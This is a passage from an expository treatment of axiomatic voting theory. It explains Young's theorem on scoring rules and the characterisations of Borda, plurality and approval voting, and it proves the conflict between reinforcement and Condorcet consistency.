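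Under instant-runoff voting, by contrast, an alternative's region can have a dent. In the example with two districts, North and South both lie in *a*'s region, but the combined electorate, on the ray exactly halfway between them, does not. The region still has flat sides, because each step of the count compares two totals. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) studies *hyperplane rules*, a wide class in which finitely many hyperplanes through the origin separate the outcomes. A *hyperplane* is a flat surface with one dimension less than the space around it, such as a line in the plane or a plane in ordinary space. Flat borders are not enough for reinforcement, which requires each alternative's whole region to be a single cone without dents.

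For three alternatives the profiles have six dimensions, but one can draw the regions of a simple scoring rule in a plane. Subtracting the average total from each alternative's total gives three numbers that add up to zero, so two dimensions are enough to show them. Each alternative has an axis running from a central point, with 120 degrees between axes, and the plane divides into three equal wedges, each centred on one axis. Alternative *a* wins at profiles inside its wedge, two alternatives tie on the border between their wedges, and all three tie at the centre.

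Each ballot is an arrow on this paper, and laying the arrows end to end gives the result of an election. If two electorates' sums both lie in *a*'s wedge, their combined sum does too. If one electorate's sum lies on the border between *a* and *b* and the other's lies strictly inside *a*'s wedge, the combined sum also lies strictly inside *a*'s wedge. This is the second half of reinforcement, which excludes *b* from the combined result because *b* lost in one of the electorates.

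The rule determines where the arrows point. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place $s$ and a third place 0. Under plurality ($s = 0$), the arrows for *abc* and *acb* ballots both point along *a*'s axis. As $s$ rises, the *abc* arrow turns towards *b*. Under Borda's rule ($s = \tfrac12$) it has turned by 30 degrees, and the arrows for the six possible ballots are evenly spaced. At $s = 1$, where the rule elects the alternative with the fewest last places, the *abc* arrow lies on the border between *a* and *b*, so a lone *abc* voter produces a tie between them.

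### The proof

The earlier argument that plurality satisfies reinforcement also covers composite scoring rules, if one compares the totals list by list.

The converse is harder to prove. Merlin reproduces Young's proof for collective rankings, which treats one pair of alternatives at a time. A proof for winners can follow the same plan, replacing some of Young's algebra with an average over renamings.

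*Step 1 (fractional and negative numbers of voters).* Let $e$ be the profile with exactly one voter for each of the $m!$ rankings. Renaming the alternatives only reshuffles these voters, so by neutrality all alternatives tie at $e$. Reinforcement then gives $f(R + e) = f(R)$ for every profile $R$, because intersecting $f(R)$ with the set of all alternatives leaves it unchanged.

Because adding $e$ never changes the outcome, the rule can be extended to profiles with negative numbers. The outcome for such a profile is the one obtained after adding enough copies of $e$ to make every number non-negative. For example, "one *abc* voter minus one *bca* voter" becomes two *abc* voters, no *bca* voter and one voter for each of the other four rankings. Multiplying by a common denominator first handles fractions, and homogeneity ensures that the choice of denominator makes no difference. The extended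 rule still satisfies reinforcement and neutrality. At the zero profile, which is $e - e$, all alternatives tie.

This step explains the need for an unlimited electorate. With ten alternatives, $e$ alone has 3,628,800 voters.

*Step 2.* The profiles at which a given alternative wins form a convex cone, as in the picture above. The $m$ cones together cover the space because some alternative always wins. Renaming *a* as *b* turns *a*'s cone into *b*'s, so the cones all have the same shape.

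A profile $R$ and its opposite $-R$ have no winner in common unless all alternatives tie at both. If they share a winner, then by reinforcement their common winners are exactly the winners at $R - R = 0$, where all alternatives tie. Every alternative therefore wins at both $R$ and $-R$.

*Step 3. Only rank counts matter.* Suppose *a* wins at $R$. Apply to $R$ each of the $(m-1)!$ renamings that leave *a* fixed and permute the other alternatives, and let $R_a$ be the sum of the resulting profiles. By neutrality, *a* wins in each of these profiles, so it also wins at $R_a$. If some alternative lost at $R$, then every rival of *a* loses in at least one of the profiles, because some renaming puts it in the loser's place. By the second half of reinforcement, *a* is then the only winner at $R_a$.

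The sum $R_a$ depends only on how many voters put *a* in each place. For example, in the profile of nineteen voters from the first section, *b* has 6 first places, 9 second places and 4 third places. The only renaming that leaves *b* fixed, apart from the one that changes nothing, exchanges *a* and *c*. Adding the original and exchanged profiles gives 6 voters for each ranking with *b* first, 9 for each with *b* second and 4 for each with *b* third.

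Now suppose that all rank counts are zero for every alternative in some profile $R$, which is possible because negative numbers of voters are allowed. Let *a* be any winner at $R$. Then $R_a$ is the zero profile, where all alternatives tie, so *a* is not the only winner there. Therefore, no alternative loses at $R$.

If two profiles $R$ and $R'$ have the same rank counts, their difference therefore produces a complete tie, and adding this difference to $R'$ gives $f(R) = f(R')$. So the outcome depends only on how often each alternative holds each place. For three alternatives, this removes one of the six dimensions. The ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab* have the same rank counts as *acb*, *bac* and *cba*, so replacing one Condorcet cycle with the opposite one does not change the outcome. For five alternatives, the number of dimensions falls from 120 to 17.

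Young's argument for rankings starts instead from profiles in which *a* and *b* hold each place equally often. With three alternatives, Merlin builds all such profiles from four: the two cycles, the pair *cab* and *cba*, and the pair *acb* and *bca*. In each of the four, some renaming that takes *a* to *b* leaves the profile unchanged, so *a* and *b* must tie in the collective ranking. Reinforcement extends the tie to every combination of the four. Whether *a* or *b* ranks higher can then depend only on the differences between how often each holds each place.

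*Step 4. The points come from a hyperplane.* Let $t = (t_1, \dots, t_m)$ be any list of rank counts for *a*, and consider the profile in which every ranking with *a* in place $k$ occurs $t_k$ times. In this profile *a*'s rivals are interchangeable, so either *a* wins alone, all the rivals win and *a* loses, or everyone ties.

Let $P$ be the set of lists $t$ for which *a* wins alone. $P$ is a convex cone by reinforcement. The lists for which *a* loses are exactly the negatives of the lists in $P$, by the remark on opposite profiles. So $P$ and its mirror image fill the whole space of lists, apart from ties. If $P$ is empty, the rule always produces a complete tie, so it is the scoring rule that gives 0 points for every place.

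Otherwise a standard theorem of geometry provides a hyperplane through the origin with $P$ on one side and its mirror image on the other. A hyperplane has an equation of the form

$$s_1 t_1 + s_2 t_2 + \dots + s_m t_m = 0,$$

and the coefficients $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the points. The left-hand side is the total that *a* receives if each place $k$ is worth $s_k$. If this total is positive, *a* wins alone against its identical rivals. If it is negative, *a* loses. Young needed some preparatory lemmas here because the rule is defined only for fractional numbers of voters, so the cones have gaps at the irrational points.

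If the total is zero, *a* may still win or lose. Repeating the argument for the lists on the hyperplane gives a second hyperplane, which divides those lists and supplies a second list of points to break ties. Each round removes at least one dimension, so the process ends after at most $m - 1$ rounds.

*Step 5. The same points apply to every alternative.* By neutrality, the set $P$ is the same whichever alternative replaces *a*. A third place therefore earns *b* the same number of points as it earns *a*. *Refined Characterizations of Approval-based Committee Scoring Rules* (2023) uses neutrality in the same way in a proof about committees, to show that the hyperplanes between different pairs of outcomes are symmetric.

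So far the points only determine when an alternative beats identical rivals. To compare two alternatives in an arbitrary profile $R$, suppose *b* has a higher total than *a*, with later lists breaking ties. Let $R'$ be $R$ with *a* and *b* exchanged, and let $D = R - R'$. In $D$, the total of *b* is positive, the total of *a* is negative by the same amount, and every other alternative has rank counts of zero.

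Only *b* can win at $D$. If *a* won there, it would also win at $D_a$ by step 3, but its negative total makes it lose at $D_a$. If some third alternative *c* won at $D$, then $D_c$ would be the zero profile, so by step 3 every alternative, including *a*, would tie at $D$.

Suppose that *a* won at $R$. Then *b* would win at $R'$, because the names are exchanged. Since $R = R' + D$, reinforcement would make *b* the only winner at $R$, which contradicts the assumption. So no alternative wins if another has a higher total. If *a* and *b* have equal totals on every list, then by the same reasoning all alternatives tie at $D$. Then $f(R) = f(R')$, so *a* wins at $R$ exactly when *b* does. The winners are therefore the alternatives with the highest total, which proves the first part of the theorem.

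*Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) describes Young and Merlin's argument similarly. For each pair of candidates, a hyperplane separates the profiles where one candidate does better from those where the other does, and its coefficients define the original scoring rule.

### What continuity adds

The proof has not used continuity so far. It needs continuity only to remove the second and any further lists of points. Young's example is the rule that violated continuity earlier, plurality with ties broken by second places. With Young's alternatives $a_1, a_2, a_3$ written as *a*, *b*, *c*, one voter reports *acb* and another reports *cba*.

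| | First places for *a* | First places for *c* | Second places for *a* | Second places for *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two voters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *c* |
| $n$ copies of them | $n$ | $n$ | 0 | $n$ | *c* |
| $n$ copies and one more *acb* voter | $n+1$ | $n$ | 0 | $n+1$ | *a* |

On the flat sheet for plurality, the two voters' arrows end on the border between *a* and *c*. Adding copies of the two voters moves the end point further out along that border. The extra ballot points along *a*'s axis, so it moves the result into *a*'s wedge however many copies there are.

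Dividing the last row of the table by $n$ shows why the name "continuity" fits this example. The profile then has $1 + 1/n$ voters for *acb* and 1 voter for *cba*. As $n$ grows, it approaches the original two-voter profile. The winner is *a* for every $n$ but *c* at the limit.

The same thing happens under any rule whose second list ever makes a difference. In that case, by step 4, there is a profile $R$ where all the alternatives have equal totals on the first list and *a* wins alone through a later one. Because the first list does not give every place the same points, some ballot gives a rival more points than *a* on that list. In $nR$ plus this ballot, the rival is ahead of *a* on the first list for every $n$, so *a* never wins. Continuity would require *a* to win alone for all large enough $n$, so the second list never makes a difference under a continuous rule.

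Conversely, every simple scoring rule satisfies continuity for the same reason plurality does. Copying $R$ multiplies every lead, so with enough copies a fixed group of voters cannot overturn any of them.

Some first lists make a tie-break useless. Suppose that the three places are worth $\sqrt2$, 1 and 0 points. Because $\sqrt2$ is irrational, two alternatives can have the same total only if they have the same number of first places and the same number of second places. Their rank counts are then identical, so no second list can separate them.

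Continuity thus makes a difference only at profiles where the first list produces a tie. These profiles lie on the borders between the cones, and the borders have no volume. At all other profiles, every composite rule elects the same winner as a simple one, so someone who already accepts the other three axioms gives up little by accepting continuity. In a large election the axiom matters mainly in theory, but a small committee may tie often, and its tie-break can then decide who wins.

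### Points that rise down the ballot

The theorem does not imply that a first place is worth more than a second. A rule that elects the alternative with the most last places satisfies all four axioms, as does the rule under which all alternatives always tie. In step 4 the hyperplane can have any coefficients, because none of the axioms refers to what voters want. If everyone wrote their ballots from worst to best, the axioms would apply in the same way.

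Requiring a lone voter's favourite to win excludes these two rules, but not every strange one. Suppose that first place is worth 3 points, second place 0 and third place 2. A lone voter's favourite still wins. But if one voter reports *abc* and another *bac*, *a* and *b* get 3 points each, and *c* wins with 4 although both voters rank it last.

*Monotonicity* solves this problem. A rule is monotonic if a winner remains a winner when it moves up on somebody's ballot and the other alternatives stay in the same order. Smith proved that a point system has this property if and only if no place earns fewer points than the place below it.

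The proof of the "only if" part needs just the profile $e$ with one voter for each ranking, where all alternatives tie. If a voter who ranks *a* in place $k+1$ swaps it with the alternative just above, the total of *a* changes by $s_k - s_{k+1}$ and the other alternative's total changes by the opposite amount. If $s_k$ were smaller than $s_{k+1}$, *a* would therefore stop being a winner because a voter had moved it up.

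Merlin notes that, for collective rankings, Pareto optimality or some weaker conditions can also ensure that a lower place never earns more points than a higher one. If third place earned more points than second, the collective ranking for a single voter with the ballot *abc* would put *c* above *b*, even though that voter prefers *b* to *c*. For social preference functions, Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, includes faithfulness among the axioms and obtains scoring rules whose points never increase down the ballot. This characterisation also needs an axiom about removing alternatives, because reinforcement is weaker for whole rankings.

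When a scoring rule selects only winners rather than a full ranking, the Pareto principle does not ensure that a higher place earns at least as many points as a lower one. Suppose there are three alternatives, and first, second and third place earn 3, 0 and 1 points. If every voter ranks *a* below *b*, then *a* never comes first, so it receives at most 1 point per voter. The average over the three alternatives is $\tfrac43$ points per voter, so *a* cannot win. The rule therefore satisfies the Pareto principle, yet a voter can harm an alternative by moving it from third place to second.

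Even with the points in natural order, many scoring rules are possible. The rank counts for the nineteen voters are below, with totals for a rule that gives 1 point for a first place, $s$ for a second and 0 for a third.

| | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7 | 2 | 10 | $7 + 2s$ |
| *b* | 6 | 9 | 4 | $6 + 9s$ |
| *c* | 6 | 8 | 5 | $6 + 8s$ |

The winner is *a* if $s$ is less than $\tfrac17$ and *b* if $s$ is greater than $\tfrac17$. Young's theorem gives no reason to choose one value of $s$ over another, so two people can accept all its axioms, plus monotonicity, and still disagree about who should win.

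But they will agree about *b* and *c*. The two have the same number of first places, and *b* has more places in the top two, so *b* scores at least as high as *c* for every $s$ between 0 and 1. Fine and Fine studied the comparisons on which all point systems agree. These comparisons form a *partial* ordering, which leaves some pairs of alternatives unranked, such as *a* and *b* here. It suits someone who accepts that places should earn points but sees no reason to choose particular numbers.

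Anyone who needs a winner from every profile has to choose the scores or find another axiom that determines them. In 1974, a year before the general theorem, Young published a proof that two further axioms leave only Borda's rule.

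## Singling out one scoring rule: Borda, plurality and approval, from 1974

Young's two further axioms describe what a rule should do in two very simple situations.

- *Faithfulness:* if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite is the only winner.
- *Cancellation:* if every majority margin is zero, all alternatives tie.

In *An Axiomatization of Borda's Rule* (1974), Young proved that Borda's rule is the only social choice function that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. He did not need to assume anonymity or continuity because these four axioms imply both.

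Borda's rule satisfies cancellation because the scores depend only on the majority margins. Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, use a symmetric version of the score, in which an alternative gains a point for each one below it on a ballot and loses a point for each one above it:

$$\beta(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \text{margin of } x \text{ over } y.$$

These scores average zero and rank the alternatives in the same order as the usual scores. Among the nineteen voters of the first section, *b* beats *a* by 5 votes, and *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 1. The symmetric scores are therefore 4 for *b*, 2 for *c* and −6 for *a*.

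### From ballots to Borda scores

Young's proof discards information from the ballots until only these scores are left.

*Step 1. The outcome depends only on the margins.* Let $R$ and $R'$ be two profiles with the same margins and no voters in common. Let $Q$ be a third group of voters whose ballots reverse those in $R$. All margins are zero in $R + Q$ and in $R' + Q$, so by cancellation both produce a complete tie. By reinforcement, adding a profile that produces a complete tie does not change the outcome. Grouping $R'$ with $Q$ shows that $f(R + R' + Q) = f(R)$, and grouping $R$ with $Q$ shows that $f(R + R' + Q) = f(R')$, so $f(R) = f(R')$. If $R$ and $R'$ share voters, we can compare each of them with a copy of $R$ that uses new voters.

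Anonymity follows because the margins stay the same when two voters exchange ballots. With five alternatives, this step reduces 120 numbers to 10. Copying the electorate then extends the rule to fractional margins, much as in the general theorem.

*Step 2. Cycles have no effect.* Suppose *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, each by one vote, and all other margins are zero. Rotating *x*, *y* and *z* or permuting the other alternatives leaves these margins unchanged, so by neutrality the winners are *x*, *y* and *z*, or all the others, or all alternatives. Exchanging *x* and *y* produces the opposite cycle, which by neutrality has the same winners. The two cycles add up to zero margins, so all alternatives win in the combined election by cancellation. By reinforcement, the winners of the combined election are exactly the common winners of the two cycles, so all alternatives win at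 each cycle.

*Step 3. Only the Borda scores remain.* Any set of margins is the sum of some cycles and a part in which the margin of *x* over *y* is $(\beta(x) - \beta(y))/m$. The nineteen voters' margins split as follows.

| | *b* over *a* | *c* over *a* | *b* over *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Part from the Borda scores | 10/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| Part from the cycle | 5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |

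The cycle accounts for *c*'s narrow majority over *b*. Without it, *b* is ahead of *c*.

*Step 4. The highest score wins.* Take one ballot for each ranking with *a* on top. By faithfulness, *a* is the only winner on each ballot, so *a* is the only winner when we add the ballots together. In this sum, *a* has a positive score and its rivals all have the same negative score.

Suppose the members of some group $S$ share a positive score and everyone else shares a negative one. By neutrality, the winners are $S$, the rest, or everyone. If everyone won, adding up all renamings of the profile that keep one member *a* of $S$ fixed would produce a complete tie, but the resulting scores are ones at which *a* wins alone. If only the rest won, take some *b* outside $S$. Adding up all renamings that keep *b* fixed would make *b* the only winner, at scores opposite to those of a profile where *b* also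 wins alone. Adding these two profiles, suitably scaled, would make *b* the only winner with all scores at zero, which contradicts cancellation. So the winners are $S$.

Every list of scores is a sum of such lists. For *b*, *c* and *a* in the example,

$$(4,\ 2,\ -6) = \left(\tfrac43,\ -\tfrac23,\ -\tfrac23\right) + \left(\tfrac83,\ \tfrac83,\ -\tfrac{16}{3}\right).$$

*b* wins alone at the first list and ties with *c* at the second. It is the only winner common to both lists, so by reinforcement it wins when they are combined.

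This argument determines the winners at every profile, including those with tied scores, so continuity is not needed to rule out tie-breaks. The general theorem on scoring rules also shows this. Swapping two adjacent alternatives on a ballot changes the margin between them by 2, wherever they are on the ballot. Since only margins matter, every list of points in a composite rule must have equal gaps between adjacent places. A second list therefore cannot break a tie left by the first.

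Faithfulness excludes only two rules that the other axioms allow: Borda's rule with the points reversed, and the rule under which all candidates always tie.

### Rankings and other outcomes

In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981) proved a similar theorem for collective rankings. They used neutrality, cancellation and the pairwise form of reinforcement, but replaced faithfulness with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that an alternative benefit when a voter comes to prefer it to another.

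Their voters compare the alternatives two at a time and may contradict themselves, for example by preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. This is natural in sport, where each "voter" is one round of a tournament and a player's Borda score is the number of games that player has won.

Allowing cyclic ballots also shortens the proof. If *a* has at least as many total wins as *b*, we can redistribute the comparisons among the voters until *a* has at least as many wins as *b* on every ballot, without changing how many voters prefer *x* to *y* for any pair. The rule then ranks *a* at least as high as *b* for each voter alone and, by reinforcement, for the whole electorate. For example, the three ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab* become two ballots with the cycle above and one with the opposite cycle, so each alternative has exactly one win on every ballot.

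Reinforcement for whole rankings is essential to this result. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, require reinforcement only for the set of alternatives in last place. They keep neutrality, faithfulness and cancellation, and add that deleting the last-placed alternatives must not change the ranking of the others. Only Baldwin's rule satisfies these axioms. It removes the alternatives with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats. With the nineteen voters, it removes *a* first, and *c* then beats *b*.

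Brandl and Peters apply reinforcement to a third kind of outcome, a division of the alternatives into approved and disapproved. A school might want to divide a class into advanced pupils and beginners. A social choice function is unsuitable for this because it may put only one pupil in the advanced group if all the teachers agree on who is best. The *Borda mean rule* approves the alternatives with above-average Borda scores and disapproves those below. An alternative with exactly the average score can go in either group, so the rule can return more than one division. In the example, it approves *b* and *c*.

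Brandl and Peters proved that this is the only such rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and a stronger form of cancellation. Under the stronger axiom, an alternative with a margin of zero against every other can move freely between the two groups. The rule can approve an alternative that every voter ranks below another one, which would be odd in a single-winner election but is reasonable when the aim is to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

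### Why a supporter of plurality rejects cancellation

Suppose four voters report *abc*, *acb*, *bca* and *cba*. They split two to two on every pair of alternatives, so cancellation requires a three-way tie.

Under plurality, *a* wins with two first places against one each for *b* and *c*. A supporter of plurality can argue that this lead matters more than the balance of pairwise comparisons. A supporter of *antiplurality*, which elects the alternatives with the fewest last places, will also object to cancellation, but on the grounds that *b* and *c* should win because half of the voters rank *a* last.

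Both think the margins leave out relevant information from the ballots. As step 1 showed, someone who accepts reinforcement and cancellation has agreed to ignore that information. Young's theorem therefore gives anyone who cares especially about first or last places little reason to prefer Borda's rule.

Another argument for Borda's rule is that it never elects a *Condorcet loser*, an alternative that loses to every other by a majority. Plurality can elect one, as it does when it elects *a* in the example with nineteen voters. Borda's rule cannot, because a Condorcet loser's margins are all negative and its score is therefore below the average of zero. Merlin credits Smith, and Fishburn and William Gehrlein, with showing that no other simple scoring rule always avoids electing a Condorcet loser. A supporter of plurality may find this argument harder to dismiss than cancellation, since it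 concerns a winner whom a majority would replace with any of the others.

One can also reach Borda's rule without cancellation by weakening Arrow's independence axiom, as Maskin, in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, does.

### Plurality

Richelson's 1978 theorem characterises plurality by anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity and *reduction*. Reduction requires that if every voter ranks *y* below *x*, removing *y* from the ballots does not change the winners. The rule therefore has to be defined for every set of alternatives.

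Plurality satisfies reduction because no voter ranks *y* first, so removing *y* gives no other alternative a new first place. Borda's rule violates reduction, as Arrow showed with his example of a points count.

Continuity is redundant here, as Ching proved, and a short argument from the general theorem shows why. By that theorem, a rule that satisfies the other axioms is a composite scoring rule. Suppose that one voter reports *abc* and another *cab*. Both rank *b* below *a*, so *b* can be removed, which leaves one vote each for *a* and *c*. These two must therefore tie in the original election as well. On every list of points,

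$$s_1 + s_2 = s_3 + s_1,$$

so second and third places are worth the same. With more alternatives, one can put any number of them between *a* and *c* on the first ballot and below *a* on the second, which shows that all places below the first are worth the same.

Reduction also implies faithfulness, because with a single voter one can remove every alternative except the favourite. First places must therefore get more points than other places on the first list that matters. Every later list also distinguishes only first places from the rest, so it cannot break a tie.

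Another characterisation of plurality does need continuity. Dominique Lepelley proved in 1992 that one can replace reduction with the requirement that an alternative win if more than half of the voters rank it first. Borda's rule violates this requirement in the first section's example, where three voters rank *abc* and two rank *bca*, because it elects *b* even though a majority ranks *a* first. Plurality with second places as a tie-break satisfies the requirement, since an alternative with more than half of the first places never needs a tie-break, so continuity is needed to exclude it. Reduction excludes such tie-breaks without continuity because it also applies to tied elections.

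Other theorems use axioms closer to the definition of plurality. Sekiguchi's 2012 theorem, which Endriss and Fioravanti cite, uses anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and *tops-only*, the condition that the outcome depend only on the voters' first choices. Endriss and Fioravanti regard tops-only as a technical property with no immediate normative appeal. Someone who doubts that a voting rule should ignore second places will doubt tops-only for the same reason.

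Reduction is easier to defend, but it protects an election only from candidates whom every voter ranks below the same rival. It does not cover a spoiler who is the first choice of even a few voters, and such a candidate can change the plurality winner.

### Approval voting

In *approval voting*, each voter names any number of acceptable alternatives, and the alternative with the most approvals wins. According to Chebotarev and Shamis, Fishburn characterised this rule in 1978 by neutrality, reinforcement and *disjoint equality*. Under disjoint equality, if there are only two voters and they approve no alternative in common, every alternative that either approves wins.

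Suppose one of two voters approves *a* and *b*, and the other approves only *c*. Disjoint equality requires a three-way tie. Approval voting produces this tie because each alternative has one approval. If each voter instead divides one point equally among the alternatives they approve, *a* and *b* get half a point each and *c* wins with one point.

The two rules treat voters equally in different senses. Dividing the point gives every ballot the same total weight, but a voter who likes both *a* and *b* then has a reason to name only one of them. Approval voting avoids this problem by giving every approval the same weight, so a voter who approves two alternatives contributes twice as many points as a voter who approves one.

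*Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022), by Brandl and Peters, collects eight characterisations of approval voting, all of which use reinforcement. The basic one adds only disjoint equality and faithfulness. For these ballots, faithfulness means that a lone voter elects exactly the alternatives they approve. Others use resistance to strategic voting, agreement with majority opinion, independence of cloned alternatives, or the condition that removing inferior alternatives does not change the result.

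The basic theorem has a short proof. Suppose that *x* wins in a profile $R$ although *y* has more approvals. Give each voter in $R$ a new partner, who votes as follows:

- If the old voter approves *y* but not *x*, the partner approves only *x*.
- If the old voter approves *x* but not *y*, the partner approves only *y*.
- If the old voter approves both or neither, the partner approves both.

More partners approve only *x* than approve only *y*, so we can pair each partner who approves only *y* with one who approves only *x*. By disjoint equality, each pair elects both. The partners who approve both also elect both, and the remaining partners elect *x* alone. By reinforcement, the partners together elect only *x*. Since *x* also wins in $R$, it is the only winner in the combined electorate.

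We can instead group each old voter with their partner. Each of these pairs elects both *x* and *y*, so by reinforcement *y* also wins in the combined electorate, which is a contradiction. If *x* and *y* have equal numbers of approvals, the same construction shows that either both win or neither does. The proof uses neither neutrality nor anonymity.

If voters can rank alternatives at only two levels, approved and not approved, Borda's rule elects the approval winners. When a voter approves $k$ of the $m$ alternatives, each approved alternative is above $m-k$ others, and each of the rest is below $k$. Their symmetric Borda scores are therefore $m-k$ and $-k$, so an approval is worth $m$ points more than a non-approval, whatever $k$ is. The margin of *x* over *y* is the number of approvals for *x* minus the number for *y*, so cancellation requires a tie only when all alternatives have the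 same number of approvals.

This also clarifies the dispute about plurality. If each voter can name only one alternative, plurality satisfies cancellation, because when all pairwise margins are zero, every alternative has the same number of votes and they all tie. Plurality violates the axiom only when voters submit full rankings and the rule ignores everything below first place.

### Ballots of any kind

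Each of the theorems above applies to a fixed form of ballot, which makes it hard to compare a rule for rankings with a rule for approvals. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, let a ballot be any signal. They assume reinforcement, a condition that combines neutrality with anonymity, and *no single voter overrides*, which requires that when one voter joins an electorate, at least one of the old winners still wins.

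Borda's rule violates this last axiom with only two voters. A lone voter with *abc* elects *a*. When a voter with *bca* joins, *b* has 3 points, *a* has 2 and *c* has 1, so *b* replaces *a* as the sole winner. Under plurality, *a* and *b* would tie. A single ballot with three levels can reverse the smallest possible lead, whereas a ballot with two levels can at worst turn it into a tie, because it improves one alternative's position against another by at most one step.

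Ceron and Gonzalez proved that only *endorsement rules* satisfy the three axioms. These rules convert each ballot into a set of endorsed alternatives and elect the one with the most endorsements. To get approval voting, they add two conditions on what voters can express. For every ballot, another voter must be able to cast an opposite one that produces a complete tie, and a voter who can single-handedly elect a set of alternatives must also be able to elect any smaller non-empty set. Plurality without abstentions violates the condition on opposite ballots when there are three or more alternatives, because one vote for *a* and one for *b* leave *c* with none.

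A supporter of Borda's rule can accept all of this and still reject the axiom about single voters. In a large election, one voter can change the winner only if the lead was a few points, and it is not obvious why a result that close should have to become a tie before the winner changes.

Endriss and Fioravanti study one kind of flexible ballot, the *partial order*, which lets voters leave some pairs of alternatives unranked. A voter ranking mobile apps might prefer Instagram to Facebook and Gmail to Yahoo, but not rank either social network against either email service. Instagram and Gmail are then both at the *top*, meaning that the voter prefers no other app to either of them.

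Plurality has many possible extensions to these ballots. One gives a point to each top alternative, and another gives each top alternative as many points as there are alternatives below it. Endriss and Fioravanti characterise a class of such rules with Young's four axioms for scoring rules and two more. The first additional axiom says that when there is only one voter, only that voter's top alternatives can win. The second says that adding voters who do not have a losing alternative at the top cannot make it a winner.

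Continuity is no longer redundant for this class. One rule that violates it, a variant of an example that Endriss and Fioravanti use, gives one point to each top alternative and breaks ties by counting the ballots on which an alternative is *alone* at the top. If one voter has only *a* at the top and another has both *b* and *c* there, *a* wins on the tie-break. But however many copies of this pair there are, adding one more voter of the second kind makes *b* and *c* win. With full rankings the tie-break would have no effect, because every ballot has only one top alternative.

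Replacing continuity with a stronger axiom singles out the rule that gives one point to each top alternative, with no tie-break. Under this axiom, a voter who removes some alternatives from the top of a ballot may harm only those alternatives. The tie-break violates this axiom. If *a* and *c* are tied and a voter with *a* and *b* at the top drops *b*, then *a* may become the sole winner, which harms *c* although the position of *c* on that ballot is unchanged. The resulting rule is plurality on full rankings and approval voting on ballots with two levels.

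The table compares four rules on the axioms that separate them when there are at least three alternatives. All four satisfy neutrality, anonymity, reinforcement and continuity. The entries for approval voting refer to approval ballots, and the others refer to full rankings.

| Axiom | Borda | Plurality | Antiplurality | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cancellation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
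| Never elects a Condorcet loser | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reduction | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than half of the first places wins | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No single voter overrides | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every ballot has an opposite | Yes | No | No | Yes |

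## Reinforcement against Condorcet's principle, from 1978

Borda's rule never elects a Condorcet loser, but it can pass over a Condorcet winner, as in the first section's example with nineteen voters. Condorcet knew that other scoring rules share this problem. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* reproduces an example with 81 voters that he published in 1785. Candidate *a* beats both *b* and *c* by a majority, but *a* has 31 first places, 39 second and 11 third, while *b* has 39, 31 and 11. So *b* outscores *a* under any scoring rule that gives more points for a first place than for a second.

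A *Condorcet rule* is a social choice function that elects only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Young and Levenglick (1977) showed that no Condorcet rule satisfies reinforcement when there are three or more alternatives. Their paper, *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, appeared as a journal article in 1978.

### The proof

Let $R$ be a profile with $n$ voters in which every alternative loses to some other by a majority. The rule must elect some alternative *a*, and some alternative *b* beats *a* by a margin $k$. We then add a second electorate in which $n+k$ voters rank *a* first and *b* second, $n$ voters rank *b* first and *a* second, and all of them rank the other alternatives below these two in the same order.

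In the second electorate *a* is the Condorcet winner, so reinforcement requires *a* to be the only winner of the union. But the margin of $k$ for *a* cancels the margin of $k$ for *b*, so *a* and *b* tie in the union. Both beat every other alternative, because the second electorate is larger than the first. Young and Levenglick's version of Condorcet's principle requires the winners to be exactly the alternatives that lose to no other, so *a* and *b* must both win.

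A remark at the end of their proof covers strict Condorcet winners. If the first electorate consists of two copies of $R$ instead of one, and *a* still wins in it, then *b* beats *a* by $2k - k = k$ in the union. Since *b* also beats every other alternative there, a Condorcet rule must elect *b* alone. The smallest $R$ is a cycle of three voters with $k = 1$, which gives six voters in the first electorate and seven in the second, or thirteen in all.

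Keyvan Kardel, a student, later found a version in which the second electorate needs only three voters.

| | *acb* | *cba* | *bac* | *abc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Group two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Together | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In group one, majorities of 4 to 2 prefer *a* to *c*, *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. The three alternatives are in identical positions, so they all tie under an anonymous and neutral rule. In group two, *a* beats *b* by 2 to 1 and *c* by 3 to 0, so Condorcet's principle makes *a* the only winner. Reinforcement then requires *a* to be the only winner of the union. But among the nine voters, *b* beats both *a* and *c* by 5 to 4.

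The proof also works without anonymity and neutrality. Any rule must elect some alternative in group one, and that alternative loses to another by 4 to 2, so we can build a second group around that pair in the same way. Either half of reinforcement is enough for the contradiction, since the first requires *a* to be among the winners of the union and the second excludes everything except *a*.

*Voting Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, 2025) extends the argument to more alternatives by placing the extra ones below *a*, *b* and *c* on every ballot. Suppose one of these extra alternatives, *x*, won in group one, and three voters who all rank *x* first and *a* second are added. The three voters alone elect *x*, so by reinforcement *x* should win in the union, but *a* is the Condorcet winner there.

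### Five, eight or nine voters

In a 2022 lecture, Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters at which the theorem holds. Felix Brandt, Chris Dong and Dominik Peters answered this for three alternatives in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, though the number depends on what one assumes.

| The Condorcet rule must satisfy | Impossible from | Possible with one voter fewer |
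|---|---|---|
| Population-consistency (the first half of reinforcement) | 9 voters | A specially built rule |
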